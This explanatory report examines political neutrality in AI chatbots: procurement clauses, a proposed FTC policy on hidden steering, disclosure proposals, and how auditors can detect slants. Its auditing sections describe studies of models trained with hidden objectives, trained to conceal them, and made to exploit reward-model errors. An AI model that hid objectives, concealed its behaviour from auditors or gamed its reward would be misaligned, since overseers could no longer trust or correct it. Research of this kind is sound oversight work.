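Agencies also need contract language. When Trump signed the order, his AI adviser David Sacks told reporters that the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, would draft that language (Axios, *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars*, 2025). In December 2025, Vought still said agencies would get GSA's sample terms "when available".

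The Energy Department issued its own clause on May 8, 2026, in a letter to its contracting staff that cites OMB's memo but no GSA terms. The department's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) requires that a system's default behaviour "not systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". This standard is stricter than the executive order's because an accidental slant would also violate it.

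The clause is also easier to enforce. An agency could show a violation by putting matched questions to the system, without knowing the company's intentions. It would have to test the version it bought, since a government product may have different prompts from the public one. But unlike Anthropic's and OpenAI's standards, the clause has no exception for questions on which the evidence strongly favours one side. A model that corrects a popular falsehood might therefore violate the neutrality half of the clause while satisfying the truth-seeking half.

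The vendor must test for bias and repeat the tests at least once a year unless the department sets another schedule. The letter's guidance mentions "independent testing", but the clause assigns the bias tests to the vendor. On request, the vendor must give the department a summary of the tests and describe the system prompts and safety policies that materially affect the model's behaviour.

Vendors must give written notice before making material changes to the model's architecture, training data, safety policies or content moderation that are likely to affect neutrality. That list does not include system prompts, which caused most of Grok's political changes in 2025.

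If the department finds a violation, it can issue a notice and set a deadline for a correction plan. A vendor that misses the deadline may lose payment, have some of the system's functions suspended, get a bad performance record or lose the contract. The clause does not yet apply to the department's management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of its national laboratories. According to the letter, this is because the policy is difficult to apply to research.

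### Should vendors assess themselves?

Hickok, whose organisation campaigns for stricter rules on AI, argues that the OMB memo leaves vendors to evaluate their own products. An earlier OMB memo on buying AI requires independent evaluation, but M-26-04 does not repeat the requirement for language models. USAI.gov, the government's shared AI platform, by its own account has no guardrails "beyond those provided by our model providers". Reuters reported in December 2026 that six AI companies had agreed with the White House to hire auditors, which may provide some outside checking.

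Existing contracts are a bigger gap. Agencies must add the neutrality terms to them only "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before they extend a contract. xAI signed an 18-month contract in September 2025, so Grok could stay in use without those terms until about March 2027, nine months before the memo expires. The contract costs each agency 42 cents, so withholding payment would be no threat to xAI, but making it pay for the model's removal might be.

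The government's handling of Grok also raises doubts about whether it will enforce the rules. A coalition that includes Hickok's organisation complained to OMB that Grok was neither objective nor neutral, citing its claims about "white genocide" and its apparent scepticism about the Holocaust's death toll. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told senators that the repercussions for selling the government a model that is not truth-seeking "are pretty harsh", but Hickok had seen none by March 2026. The administration had expanded Grok's use, including on a Defense Department platform open to more than 3 million people, though the exemption for national security may cover some of that use.

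The memo requires agencies to give their own staff a way to report violations, but it does not guarantee one to members of the public who use a government chatbot. Hickok's objection that reports of bad answers go to the vendor, which has an obvious conflict of interest, is therefore only partly right.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the burden on vendors light. Agencies often buy models through resellers, who may know little about how the developer trained them. Long questionnaires add time and cost, and small vendors would probably find them hardest to complete. The order warns against "over-prescription" and tells OMB to allow for technical limits. Researchers also disagree about how to measure neutrality, as the conflicting scores for Grok 4 showed, so requiring a particular score would write one disputed method into contracts.

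Hickok replies that convenience should not outweigh people's rights, and reports that more than 20 public procurement professionals agreed in interviews that AI needs independent evaluation before purchase. The burden argument is convincing against a single compulsory score, but much weaker against requiring developers to provide their system prompts, because they already have them.

### Hidden steering as consumer deception

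The purchasing rules don't protect someone who uses ChatGPT at home. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, voted 2-0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement that would cover consumer products too (FTC, 2026). The statement addresses companies that distort their systems' answers for undisclosed ideological purposes. Such companies could be violating Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices.

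The FTC's theory starts from the premise that companies sell chatbots as tools that give the best answer the technology allows, so customers expect the system to serve their goals and not hidden ones. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists some of the FTC's examples of hidden goals, such as adjusting factual answers to fit an ideology or avoiding politically sensitive topics without telling users. The FTC also cites data suggesting that, more than 90% of the time, people accept AI answers without checking them.

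The legal test for deception dates from 1983. Applied to a chatbot's politics, it would work roughly like this:

| What the FTC must show | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The company made a claim, directly or by implication, or left out something important | OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction" |
| This was likely to mislead reasonable customers | Records showing that the company steered the answers, and that customers were unlikely to notice any disclosure |
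| The point was material, meaning that it mattered to customers' decisions | Surveys showing that customers choose a chatbot partly for its neutrality |

As the advocacy group Free Press (2026) explains, the FTC would not have to find a customer who was actually deceived or weigh the harm against any benefits. The company's motive is also irrelevant, so steering to please employees would be treated the same as steering to increase profits.

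Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), another law firm's analysis, stresses that the proposal targets intentional design choices and leaves out ordinary errors caused by technical limits. So the FTC would need to prove that a company chose to push the answers in some direction, but not why. Slanted answers would be a good reason to investigate, but they alone would not prove the case.

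The FTC can seek that proof through a civil investigative demand, an order similar to a subpoena that can require documents, written answers and testimony. A court can enforce the demand if the company refuses. Investigators could obtain the prompts, the raters' instructions and the emails in which staff discussed them. This power is much stronger than anything in the OMB memo, but the FTC generally has to keep what it collects confidential, so the public might learn the details only if a case went ahead.

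The same power could be useful without the new theory, because companies already need evidence for factual claims in their marketing. If the FTC treated OpenAI's 0.01% figure as such a claim, it could presumably demand the missing sample size and cut-off score.

A company can avoid liability by telling users about the steering, but a line in the terms of service is not enough. The more a practice would surprise users, the more prominent the notice must be. Anthropic's original description of the Fable 5 safeguard would probably have failed this test.

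At the end of August 2026, a month after the comment period closed, the Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposed statement. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) points out that even a final version would not be a rule or create new legal duties by itself. It would show how the FTC intends to use an existing law, and courts could disagree. The precedents are also of a different kind. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *CTRL + ALT + DECEIVE* (2026) describes one in which the FTC accused a company of misleading claims that its chatbot could replace human customer service staff.

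### Who decides what is accurate?

Many of the objections concern free speech. The First Amendment protects editorial choices, and companies can argue that deciding how a chatbot discusses taxes is one of them. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) complains that the FTC identified no deceived consumers and ignored Supreme Court decisions that protect both video games and social media companies' choices about what to show. The article compares the proposal with the FTC's 1978 attempt to restrict television advertising of sugary food to children, after which Congress cut back the agency's powers.

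According to Arnold & Porter, the FTC would likely answer a First Amendment objection by saying that it would punish misleading commercial statements, which the amendment does not protect. This is a good answer when a company has made a specific promise. If a company advertises that no hidden prompt favours a party, and one does, a court can find the statement false without deciding which party is right.

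This answer is weaker when the promise is only implied. The FTC assumes that every chatbot comes with a promise of accuracy, so officials would have to decide which answers break that promise. One of the FTC's examples is a company that trains its model to correct what it sees as "historical injustices" in the facts. People often disagree about whether such training distorts history or corrects a distortion in the training data. Companies could also argue that terms such as "objectivity" are too vague to enforce fairly.

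Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three digital rights groups, object that no "unaltered" model exists to use as a baseline. Tam's work on Llama supports their objection, because the base version gave partisan answers and Meta's post-training made them balanced. An official who treated every alteration as a distortion would have to prefer the base version, even though it was more partisan. The FTC can respond that its test compares the system with what customers expect, not with an earlier version of the model.

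The other main dispute is about state law. A second executive order, in December 2025, directed the FTC to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs". The FTC's main example is Colorado's AI Act, which it believes could make companies alter answers to avoid liability for discrimination. The agency argues that obeying a state law does not excuse deceiving customers, and that a state law requiring deception is invalid.

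The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, sees the proposal as a veiled attempt to override state AI laws. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, disputes that such laws require ideological bias. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* adds that Colorado's original law, since replaced, required protection against algorithmic discrimination but did not expressly require any ideology.

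The FTC's theory makes it harder to show that Colorado's law conflicts with federal law. If a prominent notice cures the deception, a company can comply with both by following Colorado's law and telling its users. Arnold & Porter suggests the FTC might respond that state laws could still be an obstacle to the federal one if they push companies into changes that are difficult to disclose fully. No court has ruled on either argument.

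### Disclosure without official values

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, has proposed a way to avoid official judgments about accuracy. Its paper *AI Transparency* (Burtell and Mahmood, 2026) argues that the public should be able to see where companies set the "ideological dial", but that the government should not decide where they set it.

One proposal would have Congress require the largest developers to publish a "system specification" covering the model's intended values, its training objectives, its policies for different kinds of content, its known limitations and any later training that shapes its answers. Developers would also publish the methods and results of their neutrality tests. Customers could use these disclosures to choose between chatbots, and people who sue a company could compare its conduct with what its competitors disclosed.

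Their evidence that companies slant models on purpose is uneven. The Gemini pictures of February 2024 are a fair example of a hidden adjustment. They also cite a public exchange in which the investor Paul Graham suggested that OpenAI bias its model towards "better policies". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied "thanks for the feature request; we'll do it", but he could easily have been joking. The case for disclosure does not depend on bad intentions, though, because customers would also benefit from knowing about honest design choices.

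The larger weakness is that a company could publish a specification and not follow it. Burtell and Mahmood acknowledge that even the documents OpenAI and Anthropic publish lack enough detail to tell whether a model's behaviour matches the stated intentions. Their main protection against a false document is to shield whistleblowers from retaliation and perhaps pay them a share of any penalty, and they do not propose independent inspection. Whistleblowers can be effective. In August 2025 one gave Reuters a 200-page Meta document that allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, and Meta removed those passages after journalists asked about them. But a whistleblower has to know about the problem, and only a few engineers might know about a steering vector.

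Compulsory specifications would also give the FTC an easier case. Once a company has publicly stated that it does not steer answers about taxes, investigators would only have to show that it does, without working out what customers implicitly expected or which tax policy is best.

### When the vendor's control is the risk

The Pentagon has raised a different concern, that a vendor could change a model after the government comes to depend on it. Its dispute with Anthropic began when the company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 on September 25, 2026, and in October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the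 full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The case was not about political neutrality, and the decision does not show that Anthropic ever misused this ability. But the same reasoning applies to neutrality claims, because a model that passes every test when a government buys it can become politically biased a month later if the vendor changes a prompt.

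The ruling is in tension with the purchasing rules. The Energy Department's clause requires a vendor to adjust its model when the government finds bias, so the department relies on the vendor's ability to change the model, which the Pentagon treats as a danger. Locking the model would remove the danger but also prevent corrections. A buyer who wants to allow corrections and still guard against the danger needs a way to detect changes that the vendor has not announced, and a contractual promise to give notice does not provide one.

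### Government pressure as a source of bias

A government that can punish companies for slanted answers can also push the answers towards its own views. The executive order gives some grounds for this concern. The only dogma it names is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", and it treats incorporating concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of the problem. A cautious vendor might conclude that a model is a commercial risk if it discusses systemic racism at length but safe if it dismisses the idea. OMB's memo and the Energy Department's clause restate the principle without mentioning diversity, and the clause as written protects every party and viewpoint.

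The disclosure rules have a similar gap. Agencies may ask about changes a vendor made to satisfy the EU or Colorado, but the memo has no matching item for changes made to satisfy the federal government. The FTC's theory, applied consistently, would cover those changes. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC's examples of questionable conduct include changing a system's answers in response to political pressure. A company that quietly moved its chatbot to the right to keep its federal contracts would deceive its customers as much as one that moved it to the left to please its staff.

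It is unclear whether this FTC would bring such a case. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation warn that the proposal invites jawboning, in which officials use informal threats to get private companies to change what they publish. An investigation is expensive even for a company that wins, so a vague standard can lead a company to change its model without any ruling. Spencer Fane notes that a later administration could use the same theory for opposite ends.

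Vendors also have some reason to fear retaliation if they publicly disagree with the government. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation of Anthropic, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals court's later decision left the Pentagon's other designation in force.

There is less evidence that the pressure has changed chatbots' politics. Brookings found a noticeable shift only in Grok, and Musk had openly wanted it to shift. GPT-5.5 still leaned heavily left in the Washington Post's test, almost a year after the executive order. The companies may have resisted the pressure, or they may sell versions to the government that they don't release to the public.

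## What could an auditor with inside access find out?

A buyer who receives a vendor's summary of its prompts and tests has to trust that the summary is accurate and complete. An auditor with access to the vendor's systems and records could compare the summary with the originals.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need inside access to AI models. As far as the public knew then, outside auditors of the leading commercial models could do little more than ask questions and read the answers. Google had told EU lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. They argue that a limited number of questions can reveal faults but never guarantee that there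 are none. An auditor who sees only answers also can't study a filter separately from the model behind it.

### What each kind of access can test

Casper and colleagues distinguish access to a model's answers, to some of its internal workings, to all of them, and to information about how the company built and deployed it. For claims of neutrality, it helps to divide access a little more finely:

| What the auditor can see | Claim it can test | What it leaves open |
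|---|---|---|
| Answers | The system treats opposing requests equally | The cause of any slant, and slants too rare or slight to notice |
| Word probabilities | The same claim, with far fewer questions | The cause of any slant |
| Weights and internal activity | The model has no slant of its own | Anything the company adds while the model runs |
| Prompts, filters, search rules and steering code | No active intervention favours a side | Interventions the company doesn't hand over |
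| Training data, raters' instructions and records | The company did not train for a slant | Slants from text that looks harmless |
| Staff and internal messages | Nobody intended a slant | Whatever people never wrote down or won't admit |

An auditor who can read a model's word probabilities can see a word's probability rise from 50% to 51% in a single comparison. Someone who reads only the answers needs about 39,000 from before the change and another 39,000 from after it to detect the same shift.

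An auditor who also has the unmodified model can invert Camargo's formula to recover the bonus for each word, apart from a constant shared by all words. The auditor can then check whether the words with the largest bonuses favour one side. A different system prompt would also change the probabilities, so both versions have to run with the same system prompt.

Casper and colleagues illustrate what access to a model's weights adds with the example of an auditor checking whether a chatbot panders to users who say they are conservative or liberal. An auditor who can only test the chatbot's answers is limited to looking for examples of pandering. With the weights, the auditor can also train a classifier to guess the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't representing the user's politics, which is much stronger evidence that it won't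 pander than finding no examples in its answers.

An auditor who finds political information inside a model usually still has to work out whether it affects the model's answers, because a model can hold partisan information and still give balanced answers, as Tam found with Llama.

Training records can help explain a slant. If they show that the people who rated the answers were unrepresentative, an auditor would know which biases to test for. Design documents can show why a company chose one option over another, and internal test results can show whether it knew about a problem and how it responded. These records, together with interviews and messages, are the best evidence of intent, which matters under the executive order's rule for developers.

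An auditor with inside access still needs to do ordinary testing. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should at least include access to the system's answers, because they show how it behaves in practice. An auditor who examined only Grok's weights in February 2025 would have missed the instruction in its prompt to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump.

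Companies worry that auditors could leak their models or trade secrets, and Casper and colleagues suggest several protections. Auditors could run their tests through an interface that doesn't let them copy the weights, or develop the tests on a mock model and have the company run them on the real one. They could also work on the company's premises, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear sites, and sign confidentiality agreements like those financial auditors sign. Casper and colleagues point out that AI companies already take a similar risk with their own employees, whom competitors regularly try to hire.

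### Can auditors find a trait that nobody has told them about?

An auditor with full access may still not know what to look for. Researchers study this problem with auditing games, in which one group plants a trait in a model and others try to find it.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a game described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a model to exploit errors in the automated scoring that companies use in post-training. For example, the model added chocolate to unsuitable recipes because it had learned that the scoring favoured chocolate. Four teams had up to three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to the weights and the training data succeeded, and the team that could only send the model questions failed. The result supports Casper and colleagues, but four teams are a small sample. The successful teams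 also had both the weights and the training data, so we can't tell which mattered more.

Games with human teams are hard to repeat because nobody can play again after learning the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an AI investigator. The researchers, several of them from Anthropic, planted 14 behaviours in copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each in four ways, which gave 56 models. Some copies learned from example conversations and others from fictional documents that described the behaviour. The researchers then trained all of them not to disclose their planted behaviour.

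The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every combination of model and tools.

| What the investigator could use | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus having the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
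| Chat, plus writing the start of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from a general safety test | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a steering vector meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools used a helper model to write many different prompts. Without the helper, they did no better than ordinary chat.

None of these three tools reads the model's internal activity, but they do require more access than a normal user gets. In the ChatGPT app, users can't write the start of the model's answer or remove the chat format. A company could let auditors do both without showing them the weights, which would be easy and useful.

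How the researchers trained a model mattered as much as which tools the investigator used. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Tools that read or changed internal activity helped the investigator somewhat on the easiest group but slightly hindered it on models trained more strongly against confessing. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator often ignored a useful tool, followed false leads, or saw the right evidence and drew the wrong conclusion.

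### Would they find a political slant?

Two of the 14 planted behaviours are political. One model expresses scepticism about AI regulation when the conversation turns to specific laws, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. Neither model was given a slant towards an American party, and nobody seems to have published an auditing game with a model that was.

The regulation case is the closest available example. In the easiest version of that model, the investigator found the behaviour in only 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat. It succeeded in 8 runs when it could see which concepts were active inside the model, in 14 with a tool that describes internal activity in words, and in 15 when it could write the start of the model's answer, with a helper's prompts. A trait that appears only on certain subjects is easy to miss in conversation, and the tools helped by suggesting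 which subject to ask about.

In another planted behaviour, the model gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treats everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely exposed it, and none of the tools that use internal activity helped. But when the investigator had the model write users' messages, it invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. This clue led the investigator to the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model. The same method might expose a model that a company had trained to answer one party's voters differently.

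A later paper reports much higher success rates on some of the same models. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, improved the honesty tool that had come last in AuditBench. They recorded a model's internal activity during honest and dishonest answers and found the direction that best separated the two. The original tool pushes every token towards honesty, while the new method checks each token's position along that direction, ρ, and changes it only if it falls below a threshold m:

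new activity = old activity + (target − ρ) × honesty direction, if ρ < m

With this tool, the investigator found the planted behaviour about 80% to 90% of the time. Herbster and colleagues reported a rate of about 40% for the original tool on the same models, but AuditBench's figures imply about 29% for half of them. The exact size of the improvement is therefore unclear. They tested the method only on models trained on fictional documents, which were the easier ones to audit. Auditors would need access to a model's weights to use the method.

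Honesty steering would probably work best on a bias that a model was deliberately trained to hide. It may not expose a bias that a model learned from lopsided web text, because nobody taught the model to hide it. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely.

The success rates have another limitation, which is that every model in AuditBench had something to find. A real auditor has to be able to clear an innocent company. Suppose that 10% of models have a planted slant, and that an auditor finds 58% of these slants but also wrongly reports one in 20% of the clean models. The chance that a reported slant is real is then:

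(0.10 × 0.58) ÷ (0.10 × 0.58 + 0.90 × 0.20) ≈ 24%

The 20% is hypothetical because AuditBench has no clean models for measuring the real rate. An auditor should therefore treat a discovery as tentative until matched questions confirm it. Researchers could measure the real rate with little effort. Phan and colleagues changed a model's political balance with about a thousand prompts, so a similar method could presumably produce left-leaning, right-leaning and balanced copies for auditors to sort.

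Anthropic's interpretability team studies what happens inside models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, from December 2026, Jack Lindsey writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that the team will concentrate on safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Tools that translate internal activity into text are more promising, and Anthropic already builds monitors on them, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. If Anthropic can't fully explain Claude, an outside auditor with a few weeks of access won't be able to certify that it has no political slant.

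### What open weights revealed about DeepSeek

When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can audit the model. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025 and also offered R1 in its own app, so outsiders could compare the two versions.

Wired tested DeepSeek's R1 model in DeepSeek's app, on another company's servers and on one of Wired's own computers (Zeyi Yang, *Here's How DeepSeek Censorship Actually Works*, 2025). Asked in the app how China treats journalists who cover sensitive topics, R1 began a long answer that mentioned censorship and detention. The answer then vanished, and a message suggested talking about maths or coding instead. Users could avoid this kind of censorship by running the model elsewhere, so it came from a filter in DeepSeek's service. Wired also found other bias that remained wherever the model ran.

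*R1dacted* (Naseh and colleagues, 2025) examined the censorship built into DeepSeek's R1 model. The study used a large set of prompts on politically sensitive subjects in China that R1 refused to answer and other models answered. Copies of R1 outside DeepSeek's control also refused, so the refusals had to come from the weights. The AI search company Perplexity later retrained R1 to answer such questions and released the result. Its engineers could do this because they had R1's weights, whereas nobody outside OpenAI can change the weights of GPT-5.6.

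The DeepSeek comparison shows whether a refusal comes from the model or from something around it, which the Oversight Board could not determine for closed models. But it can't show why R1 refuses, because DeepSeek did not publish R1's training data or its instructions to raters. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the company wrote a rule about each subject or the refusals came from a broader effort to comply with Chinese law.

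### How much assurance an audit can give

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote outside audits. Fortune (2026) reported its launch in January and summed up its idea as that AI companies shouldn't "grade their own homework". The same month, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed four levels of assurance, so that readers of an audit would know how far to trust it. The last column here applies each level to a hidden prompt that favours one party:

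| Level | Time and rough cost | Typical access | Would it find the prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of the model, word probabilities, a few internal documents | Probably not, if the company conceals it |
| 2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Samples of training data and logs, staff interviews, the system with its safeguards removed | Probably, unless the company works to conceal it |
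| 3, high | Several years, perhaps several million dollars a year | All weights and training data, relevant internal messages, the right to examine anything | Very likely |
| 4, very high | Continuous, perhaps several million dollars a year | The same, plus tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Almost certainly |

Auditors at the first two levels can catch mistakes and carelessness, but they are much less likely to catch fraud. At the first level, they accept most of the company's statements without checking them. A company that believes its chatbot is neutral could learn a lot from such an audit, but people who suspect the company of lying would have little reason to change their minds.

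Only the first level was in use when Brundage and colleagues wrote. They expected the second to be ready by mid-2026 and thought the others might be possible in 2027 if investment began soon. They estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on this kind of independent testing.

They want auditors to cover four risks: misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. Political neutrality is not included, but they accept that others could use their method with a different scope, and much of it would transfer well. For example, they warn that auditors can examine a company's best-known product and miss a riskier version elsewhere. A company could likewise serve a balanced chatbot to the public and a slanted one to a particular customer.

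They also warn that an audit can become misleading within days, because companies keep changing prompts, filters and search sources. The instructions behind Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 were live for 16 hours. An auditor who inspected the running system at one random moment that year would have had about a 1 in 550 chance of seeing them. A log of every change would have let the auditor find them months later, so a reliable log may be more useful than frequent inspections for checking neutrality.

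### The auditors promised for the end of 2026

The largest American AI companies have promised to bring in auditors, but not to check for political neutrality. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) lists independent audits among the accord's voluntary standards.

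The companies later agreed on dates. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each will hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, form an internal safety team and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each should have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

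None of these dated commitments mentions political neutrality, and none requires a company to publish what its auditor finds. The audits could still help indirectly. xAI blamed individual employees for two of Grok's political changes in 2025, and an auditor could look for the same weakness by checking who can edit a live prompt and who has to approve the edit. But the audit would have to cover prompts, and the public would need to hear the result.

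The task force that agreed the dates with the companies belongs to the Trump administration, and Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. If neutrality were added to the remit and the same officials oversaw those audits, many liberals would suspect the auditors of enforcing the administration's idea of neutrality. Conservatives would have the same suspicion under a Democratic president.

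### Who pays the auditors, and who chooses them?

Under the Accord, the companies hire their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues consider this risky even when the fee doesn't depend on the findings, because an auditor may hope for more work or fear losing access to the next model. They cite Enron's accounting scandal as a warning about auditors who depend on a few large clients. They want progress towards other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026, but don't recommend a particular one because there is little evidence about which works best.

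Some of the proposed ways to fund auditors suit safety audits better than political ones. Insurers have good reason to pay for safety audits because they want to know about anything that could lead to a large claim, but a slanted answer about taxes will rarely cost them anything. A fund run by a regulator would free auditors from depending on the companies but make them dependent on the government. For political audits, the most promising option looks like a levy on all large developers, collected and distributed by an independent body.

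That body could also assign the auditors, so that companies couldn't choose lenient ones. Brundage and colleagues suggest further safeguards from financial auditing. Lead auditors should own no shares in the company, and people who move between AI companies and auditing firms should wait before working on related audits. Auditors should also choose their own methods, disclose their financial ties, and assume the worst about anything a company withholds without a good reason.

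Organisations that call for more testing often stand to gain from it. Forum AI, which failed 90% of chatbots' answers about elections in its study, sells evaluations of AI models, so alarming results could bring it customers. *Frontier AI Auditing* has several co-authors who work for organisations that test models, including METR and Apollo Research. These interests are a reason to publish the questions, answers and scoring rules, though they don't make the findings wrong.

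Outside partners who don't sell tests still have funders, and a group's donors can make its approval less convincing to one political side even if its work is careful. The funding of Anthropic's election partners, for example, came into dispute in May 2026. The field is also small. Dean Ball, a co-author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, works at the Foundation for American Innovation, one of Anthropic's outside reviewers. Ball has criticized the hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5, which suggests that such ties don't necessarily prevent criticism, but readers of the review should know about them.

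An auditing firm that takes no money from AI companies could still be staffed almost entirely by people who vote the same way. One remedy would be to have two teams, chosen by people from opposing political sides, examine the same evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose several independently selected teams for their highest level of assurance, though their aim is to guard against deception rather than partisanship.

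If the teams had to agree on a verdict, they could deadlock. The Federal Election Commission, which enforces US campaign finance law, often does. It needs four votes to act, and one party can hold at most three of its six seats. An audit could avoid this by separating facts from judgments. Two honest teams should agree on whether a hidden prompt mentions taxes, who wrote it and when it was live. The auditors could use Stray's method to assess whether the resulting answers are fair, and publish each side's ratings without combining them into one score.

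## Can a company prove that the model examined is the model users get?

Even an audit that both political sides trust can be out of date a day later if the company changes the model's weights, system prompt or steering. Camargo adds that the same model can behave differently by region, product tier or user if the company runs it with different settings.

Sometimes even the company doesn't know that its system has changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions infrastructure bugs at Anthropic that made Claude's answers worse in 2025. The bugs went undetected for weeks, although at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

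Four kinds of tool could help to connect an audit with the system that people use:

| Tool | What it can show | Cost | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical comparison | The served system differs from a reference copy, or from itself last month | From cents a year to about a dollar a test | Works now, often without the company's help |
| Attestation by secure hardware | The machine that answered was running the listed files | Special hardware and careful engineering, but little extra computing | In use, mainly for privacy |
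| Zero-knowledge proof of an answer | A particular set of weights produced the answer | Minutes of computing, even for a small model | Research |
| Proof of training | The weights came from the listed data and steps | Out of reach for a whole large training run | Research |

### Comparing the served model with a reference copy

Suppose a tester has a copy of a model's weights and wants to know whether an online service really runs that model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, send the same prompts to both and check whether the two sets of answers could have come from one source. They compare answers in pairs, counting the positions at which both have the same token, and then calculate:

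distance = average match within the reference answers + average match within the served answers − 2 × average match between the two sets

Suppose two reference answers to a prompt agree at 12 of 50 positions on average, and so do two served answers. A reference answer and a served answer agree at only 9. The distance is then 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6, whereas two identical systems would score about 0. To check whether chance could explain this, the tester shuffles all the answers into two random groups many times and recalculates the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance of 6 or more, the tester concludes that the systems differ.

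In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts and an average of ten short answers per prompt from each system. The test detected a typical alteration, such as compressing the weights to save money, 77.4% of the time. They then ran it on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at a cost of less than a dollar per check. Eleven gave answers that differed measurably from those of Meta's published weights.

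Fine-tuning a model on computer code changed its continuations of Wikipedia articles enough for the test to detect the difference. A political slant that a company trains into the weights might therefore show up even in answers about other subjects. Testers still need to include political prompts to detect a steering vector that the company switches on only for political questions.

Nobody outside OpenAI has a reference copy of the model behind ChatGPT. An auditor with inside access could do without one by collecting a few hundred answers from the audited system and later comparing them with the public service's answers.

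*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to check regularly whether the model behind an API has changed. The method sends the model the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary a little between identical requests, so the method compares averages. It can detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning. A year of hourly checks costs about $0.14, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues.

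Over more than four months, the researchers tracked 189 services this way and found 37 suspected changes, including one in xAI's Grok 4, but none in 19 OpenAI services. xAI did not reply when they asked about earlier changes, and two other providers declined to give details. Only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, return the probabilities the method needs.

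The 2026 paper by Chauvin and colleagues removes that limit by looking for prompts on which two possible first words are almost tied. Most services let the tester lower the temperature, T, a setting that controls how random the choice of words is. If d is the gap between the two words' scores, then:

odds of the leading word = e^(d/T)

If an update moves the gap between a model's scores for two possible answers from 0 to 0.05, the odds at the usual temperature of 1 go from even to 1.05 to 1, a change that would take thousands of answers to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, the odds go from even to about 148 to 1, which a handful of answers can reveal. The method needs only the text of the answers and costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only tests. The researchers tried it on 131 live services.

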